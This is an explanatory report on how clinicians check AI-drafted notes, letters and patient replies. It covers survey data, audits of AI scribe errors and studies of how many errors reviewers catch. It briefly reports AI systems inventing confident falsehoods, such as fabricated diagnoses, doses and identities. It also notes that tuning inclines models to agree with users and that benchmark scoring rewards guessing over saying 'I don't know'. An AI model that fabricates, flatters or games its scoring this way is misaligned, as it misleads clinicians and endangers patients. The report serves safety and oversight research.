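# Checking AI output in clinical work: what can be delegated and what needs a second authoritative source

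## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop in clinical work?

In clinical work, a human in the loop is a person who checks an AI system's output before it affects a patient's care. The phrase has become common because clinicians now use large language models (LLMs) for some of their writing. LLMs are AI systems that write text by predicting what is likely to follow the text they are given. Doctors, nurses and practice staff use them to draft consultation notes, letters, discharge summaries, patient information and replies to patients' messages. They also ask LLMs about doses, guidelines or the possible causes of a symptom.

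How well a human in the loop protects the patient depends largely on whether they have something to check the AI's output against, and less on whether they formally approved it. A clinician who asks for a draft of a referral letter already has the information it should restate, and can compare the two. When clinicians ask a question, such as what dose to give, they usually don't know the answer, so they have nothing at hand to compare the output with.

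In this report, an AI draft is text from an AI system that no person has yet approved. The source record is the material a draft should restate, such as the consultation, the patient's chart or the clinician's dictation. An AI scribe is a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

### How common these uses are

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gathered responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% had adopted at least one of 17 listed AI uses in their practice. The Association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

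*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,004 UK general practitioners (GPs) in January 2026. Of these, 52% used generative AI in clinical practice, compared with 25% in 2025 and 20% in 2024. Two-thirds of the users reported using ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and 46% reported using Heidi Health, an AI scribe. The respondents all belonged to one online network for doctors and received a shopping voucher, so the sample may overrepresent GPs who are keen on digital technology.

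The table compares the two surveys. Blease and colleagues report each task as a share of users, which the table converts to a share of all 1,004 respondents. A dash means the published results list no such use.

| Use | US physicians (American Medical Association) | UK GPs (Blease and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 39% | – |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 30% | – |
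| Visit notes and other documentation | 28% (includes billing codes) | 21% during the consultation, 16% after it |
| Summaries of the patient's chart | 28% | 6% |
| Letters | – | 27%, and 16% for referrals |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 19% | – |
| Translation | 18% | – |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% | 14% |
| Treatment options | – | 14% |

The American question covered AI of every kind, so "help with diagnosis" may include software that reads scans. The share of US physicians who use AI to look things up (the top row) rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, overtaking note-writing. This is also the use in which the clinician is least likely to know the answer already. Among British users, 47% of locums (doctors who fill in at different practices) used AI for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, compared with 21% of GP partners. German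 GP trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* also said they used chatbots to ask about doses, compare drugs and explore possible diagnoses.

Fewer figures are available for hospitals. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026 and found that 44% used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. Of these regular users, 79% wrote referral and discharge letters with it, 70% wrote discharge summaries, and nearly all used ChatGPT.

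AI scribes have spread quickly. In August 2025, 14% of UK GPs used one, according to *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that 27 different scribes are in use across the health service in England.

### Why a false sentence reads as well as a true one

Developers first train an LLM on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next, then tune it to follow instructions and be helpful. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the resulting system predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Its training text also stops at a fixed date, so a guideline change from last month may be missing. Tuning also makes the model inclined to agree with the user, so asking it "this is right, isn't it?" is a poor way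 to check anything.

Grammar, spelling and a professional tone appear throughout the training text, so a model learns them very well. A particular person's birthday may appear once or never, and the model can't work it out from a pattern. If asked, it can still produce a well-formed date. People in the field call such confident inventions hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one computer scientist's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

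That computer scientist, Adam Tauman Kalai, is also the first author of a mathematical account of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing a text with an easier task, sorting texts into valid ones and errors. The test set is half valid texts and half errors, and the model does the sorting: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

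error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the true frequencies. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. And δ should be small after the first stage of training, because that training pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies. So where a model cannot tell true from false, it must write falsehoods, even if its training text contained none.

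"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. After the first training stage, a model's hallucination rate on these facts is at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which occur many times. By analogy, a model is probably more reliable on the usual adult dose of a common drug than on a rare interaction or a local referral threshold.

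Later training removes many of these errors, but an incentive to guess remains. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

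This theory is about facts that a model has to recall. An LLM that drafts a clinic letter has the relevant facts in its input, so the birthday rule sets no minimum for its errors there. But output from these tools is still, as Stoiacovici and colleagues put it, "fluent whether or not it is correct", so a reviewer can't use polish as a sign of accuracy.

### Additions, alterations and omissions

A draft can depart from its source record in three ways. The first is an addition, a statement that the record does not support, such as a description of a normal chest examination when nobody examined the chest.

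An alteration changes a fact in the source record. In a case reported by The Next Web, a patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", so the summary listed her as having a serious neurological condition. Although the scribe only left out a word, the error counts as an alteration because it reversed the fact.

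An AI summary can leave out something that matters. A patient quoted in Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) said that, several times, the GP had not seen information the patient had typed into the practice's online triage system, which uses AI to summarise entries. The information may have been lost at some point other than the summary.

Ontario's auditor general found faults of all three types in AI scribes that the provincial government had recommended. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes the information the scribes generated as "incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated".

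### Reading a draft and verifying it

Reading a draft to check that it makes sense catches contradictions, garbled sentences and impossibilities such as a pregnancy in an elderly man. It would not have caught "demyelination", which is a plausible finding in a test result, and it is poor at catching omissions, because they leave nothing odd on the page.

Verification means checking the draft for errors against something other than the draft itself. For anything that restates the patient's story, that is the source record. This is difficult with an AI scribe because the source record is a conversation that has ended, so the clinician compares the note with their memory of it. A transcript helps, but it usually comes from the same product that wrote the note.

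To check a general medical fact, the clinician needs to look it up in a second authoritative source, meaning one that is current, accountable and produced independently of the AI output. One document may need checking against both the chart and a second source. For example, the chart can confirm the doses a patient took on the ward, but a warning about which painkillers to avoid with those drugs is general pharmacology and needs the second source.

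Asking the model again is a weaker check because both answers come from the same training and share the same gaps. A second check adds most when its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that they coincide no more often than chance predicts. Kalai and colleagues tried a version of this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a factual question twice and withheld its answer if it judged that the two disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

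It is hard to determine how much verification happens in practice. Regular users in the Romanian survey estimated that they verified 70% of AI outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Even by their own estimate, 30% did not get a full check, and for some of the rest, users may have read the output carefully without comparing it with the patient's chart.

### Approving, monitoring and leaving the system alone

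The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines distinguish several kinds of human oversight, which Chen applies to healthcare in *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each output, as when a GP reads and signs every letter. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system as it runs and steps in when an alert or audit finds a problem. Chen thinks this suits large-scale work such as monitoring population health. A system acts alone when its output takes effect without anyone approving or monitoring it, as when a chatbot's reply goes straight to a patient.

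The guidelines also use the term "human in command" for the authority that decides whether and where to use a system and can switch it off. A hospital can be in command in this sense without knowing what a particular message contained.

In a busy clinic, doctors can easily slip from approving AI output to monitoring it without anyone deciding that they should. A doctor who glances at forty letters and signs them at the end of the day is formally in the loop but in practice only monitoring the AI. Chen warns that an overloaded or overly deferential clinician adds little protection, even where the rules require formal approval. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, compares the clinician's new position with that of airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned them from operators into supervisors. Pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the system too much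 and lost manual skill. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with less scrutiny than it deserves, is the clinical version of that over-trust.

### From draft to patient

A text usually goes through five steps. The AI system drafts it, a person reviews it, that person saves or signs it, the text goes out, and the patient or the next clinician reads it. Release is the step after which the text reaches the patient, another clinician or the permanent record. The clinician releases a reply to a patient by pressing send. Saving a note already releases it, because the next person to open the chart will rely on what is there.

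In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, a routine annual check for people with diabetes, although he did not have diabetes (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Fortune). At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they went through his notes together. The diabetes entry came from Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes for the documents a GP practice receives.

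The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at around the time of the entry, but the summary omitted this. Instead, it described him arriving with chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed these to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and added type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. The document supposedly came from a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". That address looks like template filler, so the error may not have been an ordinary misreading of a hospital letter, but Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

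A person had reviewed the draft. Matthew Noble, an NHS spokesperson, told Nolan that a medical summariser, a staff member who condenses documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version. The summariser was then distracted and saved the original instead. The false diagnosis presumably led to the screening invitation, though Nolan could not confirm the link.

The reviewer noticed the errors but then saved the draft with them still in it. This is a good reason to define the catch rate as the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer corrects before release, so that errors noticed but still filed don't count as caught. Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view seems more accurate, regardless of who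 is legally responsible for the entry, because people in busy practices get distracted every day and one wrong save was enough here to put a fabricated history into the record.

After the text is released, the only people left to check it are those who read it next. In the London case, that was a nurse, at an appointment that happened to be the next day. Often it is the patient, whom AHRQ counts as an additional human in the loop. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts from patients who found errors that staff had missed. One was the woman with the "demyelination" result, who recognised the mistake because she works in healthcare. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS App and did not recognise the conversation in them.

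Most patients are worse placed to do this. They may not know the vocabulary, or that there is an AI draft to check. In a YouGov poll for Healthwatch England in April 2026, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were not aware of an AI scribe being used, though in some cases there was no doubt none in use. Of all 4,039 adults polled, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking what the scribe wrote.

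## What errors do AI drafts contain, and how often?

Most of the evidence on errors in AI drafts comes from AI scribes, which researchers have audited more closely than any other product that drafts clinical text. Published error rates range from 1% of sentences to nearly every note, depending on who counts the errors and how.

### An audit of three scribes

In the August 2026 preprint *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. They call the products Scribes A, B and C and will not identify them. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

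Claude Opus 5 checked every note against its transcript twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of those 5,898, with instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defend the note at all. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. About one in ten of the 5,898 (618) remained after this review.

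Those findings came from 177 notes, which means that 31.3% of all notes contained at least one confirmed error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C. Scribe A received the transcript as text while the other two worked from audio, so these figures don't rank the scribes fairly. The planted traps did not inflate the overall share, since 18% of notes from the scenarios with traps contained an error, compared with 43% for the UK recordings, where the scribes did worst.

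The figure of 618 counts some errors more than once, because several of the twelve searches could find the same one. The researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. Double counting does not affect the share of notes with an error.

A physician co-author reviewed 21 of the confirmed findings, mixed with rejected ones and without labels, and upheld 20. An independent clinician upheld all 12 confirmed findings in a separate sample. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine errors. Either the models rejected too many findings or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags to them, and the samples are too small to tell which.

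### What the scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues sorted the findings by similarity into 17 groups. The table shows the five largest and one small group that fitted no published classification of scribe errors.

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 | Two paracetamol tablets four times a day became one |
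| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The clinician told the patient it was probably gastroenteritis, and the note had only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became "August 9, 2026" |
| Physical examination during a telephone call | 42 | 13 | 10 | Findings from an examination that could not have happened |
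| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A splint the clinician had decided against |

The errors with allergies and medicines are probably the most dangerous. Scribe C listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, for a patient who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. It also recorded Cetraben, a moisturising cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and Scribe B wrote down an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later clinician who trusted that entry might withhold it.

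The scribes invented identities in the same way, by filling a gap with something specific instead of marking it as unknown. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The made-up hospital address in the London screening case looks similar. A scribe connected to the patient's record would normally have the patient's name, sex and appointment date, so Fox and colleagues recalculated their result without the invented identities and dates. They found that 24.8% of notes still contained an error.

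Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note had an examination section describing the rash. The next reader would mistake the patient's description for a clinician's observation. The researchers did not know how many of the other consultations were remote, so the ten affected calls can't be converted into a rate.

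The retracted treatment comes from a single consultation, so it shows that this kind of error can happen but not how often. The clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still) and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes wrote that the spica had been applied.

In a related and more common fault, all three scribes sometimes recorded plans as if they had already been carried out. An ECG (a heart tracing) that the patient still had to book appeared as done in clinic that day, which would give a colleague reading the note no reason to order one. A choice between two antibiotics appeared as two prescriptions. Of the 46 findings of this kind, 44 fell into the most serious of three grades, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety.

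### Limits of the audit

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which probably raised the number of invented identities. The consultations were acted, which may have lowered the number of other errors, because real consultations are longer and messier. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) reviews research showing that background noise, distance from the microphone, accents and speech disorders all make transcription less accurate. The acted consultations were all in English and from general practice or outpatient clinics, so the result does not carry over to discharge summaries.

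Two choices lowered the error count. Claude Opus 5 discarded 7,780 of its own proposed errors as unimportant, and nobody checked the discarded errors. The researchers also did not look for errors in medical codes or for stigmatising language.

Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that error rates need scrutiny. The researchers didn't use Composo's products in the measurements, and they published every prompt and all 618 findings with the supporting transcript quotes. They withheld the notes because of the scribe products' terms of service, so outsiders can rerun the method but can't recheck the figures for each scribe.

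### Why published rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instruction to reject whatever the models could defend. For 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, they gave Claude Opus 5 a more lenient instruction to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want to correct it before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

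| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can have an error rate of 28% under the strict review or 97% under the lenient one. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction also doubled the share of notes with an error. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had confirmed and added 889 more, so the two standards agree about the clearest errors but differ on whether less clear ones count. Neither figure is the true rate, but for a clinic worried about harm, the strict one seems more useful as a minimum because each error in it remained after a determined attempt to explain it away.

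Human reviewers have thresholds too, but audits rarely report how much these affect the results. Fox and colleagues cite one exception, from Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who work for a documentation software company. When they began counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation, the share they flagged on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. This helps explain why *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, found published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

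### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The 1.47% at the bottom of that range matches the rate reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from consultation transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note left out.

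These rates sound far lower than one note in three, but a note has many sentences. The average here was about 29. If hallucinations fell on sentences at random, independently of each other, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35

or 35%. In fact the hallucinations came in bunches. In one of the 18 set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tried, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of facts, and this produced 54 hallucinations in only 25 notes. Treating that set-up separately brings the estimate down to about 31%. It would be wrong to read this as agreement with Fox and colleagues, whose count includes omissions and uses a different standard. But a rate of 1.47% and a rate of around 30% can describe the same set of notes.

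The same calculation for omissions, with about 110 transcript sentences per consultation, gives 98% of notes. Most of these omissions were minor.

The 1.47% is an average over the 18 set-ups, not the error rate of any product. One of the best set-ups produced three hallucinations in 25 notes and left out nothing that could have changed the patient's care. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study's method is more useful today than its rates.

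### How many of the errors are omissions?

Human reviewers have mostly found that omissions outnumber every other kind of error. Fox and colleagues compare their own results with three such audits:

- Biro and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.
- Anderson and colleagues (2025) tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits and put the share at 76%.
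- Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found 86%, though they used ChatGPT-4 directly and did not test a scribe.

In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 33.5% of findings were alterations, 29.3% were additions and only 23.1% were omissions. The rest were misplaced or hard to classify.

One reason is that the models confirmed omissions less often than most other errors. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement and easier to dispute. The models confirmed 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, 25% of the fabrications and only 6% of the omissions. Had they confirmed omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class. They also rejected a proposed omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections that the researchers re-examined.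 A clinician who looks under "allergies" may well miss an allergy that is recorded only in the history.

A more lenient instruction made little difference, though. In the 115 notes that the researchers reviewed again, omissions rose from 24% to 28% of confirmed errors. Omissions made up 31% of the errors that Claude Opus 5 had proposed in those notes, so confirming them all would still have left the share well below 54%. Human reviewers who read for what is missing probably find a different mix of errors to begin with, and the products and consultations also differed between audits.

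Results differ less between studies when researchers count notes with errors instead of individual errors. Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to assess 356 of their own scribe-drafted notes from real clinics, and 18% had an accidental omission. In Fox and colleagues' study, 15.4% of notes did.

Omissions are probably the most common error in scribe notes, judging by human reviewers' findings, though each one is less likely to matter than a hallucination. The doctors working with Asgari and colleagues rated 17% of omissions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of hallucinations. But there were so many omissions that the major ones still outnumbered the major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

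Some omissions may not appear in any of these counts. A review from Edinburgh's Usher Institute found that AI summaries tend to favour clinical information over patients' own accounts of their illness. An auditor checking summaries against a list of clinical facts wouldn't notice that those accounts were missing.

### Compared with notes that clinicians write

Clinicians' own notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues that found an average of one error and four omissions per clinician-written note. The GPT-4 notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, which looks slightly better, but different reviewers counted them. Asgari and colleagues also asked clinicians to write notes from transcripts, and these had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI notes. But the clinicians had not met the patients, so this is weak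 evidence of how well doctors write up their own consultations.

Clinicians did better in other comparisons. Palm and colleagues (2025), who all had ties to the company whose AI scribe they tested, found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Some of that 20% may be things the physician saw but didn't say aloud. Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 30 raters score notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people without knowing which were which, and the AI scribes scored lower on every aspect of quality. The raters used a modified version of a scale that was unreliable in a 2017 study, where two ratings of the same emergency department notes barely agreed (correlation 0.07).

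*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) reports a result in the same direction for notes that hand an emergency patient over to another team. Raters gave the LLM's notes 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and the physicians' notes 4.90.

On this evidence, clinicians' notes seem somewhat better than AI drafts, but the question is still open. Fox and colleagues audited no clinician-written notes, and nobody has yet applied their method to both kinds. Even if the totals were equal, the types of error would probably differ, because a doctor writing up a telephone call knows that they didn't examine the patient and is unlikely to record an examination by mistake.

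### What patients report

Healthwatch England published its findings on scribes in July 2026, and newspapers reported them at the end of August. Besides its poll, Healthwatch collected 44 accounts from members of the public who chose to respond. The "null demyelination" result came from an MRI scan summary, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*.

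The Next Web describes three more of the watchdog's cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should request a repeat prescription of migraine medication. Another note wrongly recorded that a doctor had told the patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. All three errors involve medicines, as did the largest group of errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues.

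These reports indicate that such errors occur in real care and that some get past the clinician and reach the patient, which a laboratory audit can't show.

These patient reports can't show how often AI scribes make errors, because nobody knows how many scribe notes the respondents, or patients in general, have read. People with a bad experience are more likely to write in, which makes errors look more common than they are. But many errors go unreported because patients never notice them. Some patients may also blame an AI scribe for a person's mistake.

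A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. An earlier Healthwatch England analysis, covering all uses of AI, found that 89% of the feedback it received on the subject in 2025 came in the second half of the year. AI may have made more mistakes in those months, but more practices were also adopting it and more patients had heard of it. Not every account was negative, and one patient found the clinic's letter to their GP more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

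## How many errors do clinicians catch when they review a draft?

Clinicians caught between about a quarter and four-fifths of the errors in AI drafts in the few studies that have measured this, depending on the kind of error. The catch rate is harder to measure than the error rate because researchers need to know what was wrong with a draft before the reviewer changed it. They can plant errors, or compare the original draft with both the source record and the released version. Many studies of review do neither and only record how much of the text clinicians changed.

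### Planted errors in replies to patients

Besides auditing two scribes, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians review AI replies to patients, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each read 18 simulated messages and edited the AI reply to each one before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

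- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach virus when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians caught an average of about one-third of the four faulty replies. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

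Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four people per reply must have edited the text but left the error in. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them, presumably without yet knowing what they had missed.

Only the misspelling was visible in the reply itself. A physician had to know or look up the current guidance to notice that the vaccination advice was outdated. To notice the two emergencies, they had to read the patient's message and decide for themselves what might be wrong.

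The researchers planted the errors, so these figures measure the reviewers' performance, not any particular model's. The study was small, with only twenty physicians and four errors, and people may read a fictitious patient's message less carefully than a real one. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the replies were faulty. If serious errors are rarer in practice, reviewers may find it even harder to stay alert for them.

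### A trial in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial that appeared as a preprint in October 2026. Researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from standard templates or one drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers, then reviewed and signed by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

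Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). Because there were so few errors, the true catch rates could be about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, assuming the errors are independent. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

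A wrong expansion is an alteration in which the draft spells out shorthand from the chart with the wrong meaning. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. A doctor who has just seen the child will probably notice an invented finding, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it is a real medical term where the reader expects one. The doctor has to look back at the chart to see that it is wrong.

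Four additions and 16 wrong expansions remained after review, but the trial's assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is the most reassuring result in this area, and it suggests that not every missed error endangers a patient. But 58 AI-assisted documents are too few to rule out rare harm. If 5% of such documents contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would still have about a one in twenty chance of including none. The trial also took place in a single hospital and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

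### Omissions and other kinds of error

*For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical documentation, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That kind of speech recognition turns sounds into words, so its mistakes often produce a word that makes no sense in the sentence, which a reader can spot without the recording. An LLM's mistakes are harder to spot this way because its sentences usually make sense even when they are wrong.

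Omissions leave nothing odd on the page to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares published figures on how many omissions people find. Besides the study by Biro and colleagues, it cites Bedi and colleagues (2026), who tested clinicians who had the source document in front of them, and Shen and colleagues (2026), who tested 12 radiologists on missing words. The table compares these figures with the results of the paediatric trial.

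| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency clinicians (paediatric trial) | Additions | 82% |
| Emergency clinicians (paediatric trial) | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
| Primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Factual errors in replies | About a quarter to a third |
| Primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Omissions in replies | About a quarter to a third |
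| Clinicians with the source alongside (Bedi and colleagues) | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Missing words | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |

The radiologists had the easiest task, since a missing word often leaves a sentence that reads oddly. They still missed more than a third on average, and the best radiologist did more than twice as well as the worst. Clinicians who had the source in view caught 50.4% of omissions. That figure is more relevant to clinical notes, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats it as an optimistic upper limit.

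The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues were as poor at finding omissions as they were at finding other errors, though with only four errors in the study, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Nobody has published a figure for how often clinicians notice that a fact is missing from the expected section when it appears elsewhere in the document.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

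Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested review under a strict time limit in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They studied the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay, for 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York from December 2023. Each patient had one version written by the clinicians who had treated them and another by a tool built into the hospital's record system. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older models, so the quality of its drafts is mainly of historical interest.

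Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Eight attending physicians (the senior doctors on a ward) then compared the edited versions in pairs.

The attending physicians rated the LLM and clinician-written versions about equal overall and found the LLM versions more complete. On accuracy, they saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons. They judged that the clinician-written version had less invented or erroneous content in 52 comparisons and that the LLM version had less in 19. The difference was slight in 43 of those 52, and they attributed many of the LLM's errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

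*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes this as people trusting polished AI output and overlooking its mistakes. William Small, the lead author, told the magazine that users need to know AI output can be convincing even when it is wrong.

The paper lists automation bias as only one of several possible causes, along with the model's training, the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes, and the design of the study. The attending physicians saw only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many errors the residents started with or what share they caught. The LLM drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. To fit a long record into GPT-4, the tool had to work from summaries of summaries, and this often put events in the wrong order.

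The residents also didn't know which summaries came from an LLM, although they may have guessed. If they checked the LLM's text less strictly without recognising it, they were responding to good prose rather than a machine's authority, and telling clinicians to distrust AI might do little to fix the problem. The three-minute limit probably mattered too, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that it may have increased the number of errors left in.

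### How much do clinicians say they check?

In the Romanian survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, 56 regular users estimated that they verified an average of 70% of AI outputs line by line, but their estimates varied widely. Of these users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient if they had not corrected it.

Users who trusted the output more tended to verify less of it (correlation −0.31). Those who had come across a clinically relevant error verified 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the rest. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish that trust makes people check less or that finding an error makes them check more. The influence could run the other way, because someone who rarely checks will rarely find an error and so has little reason to lose trust.

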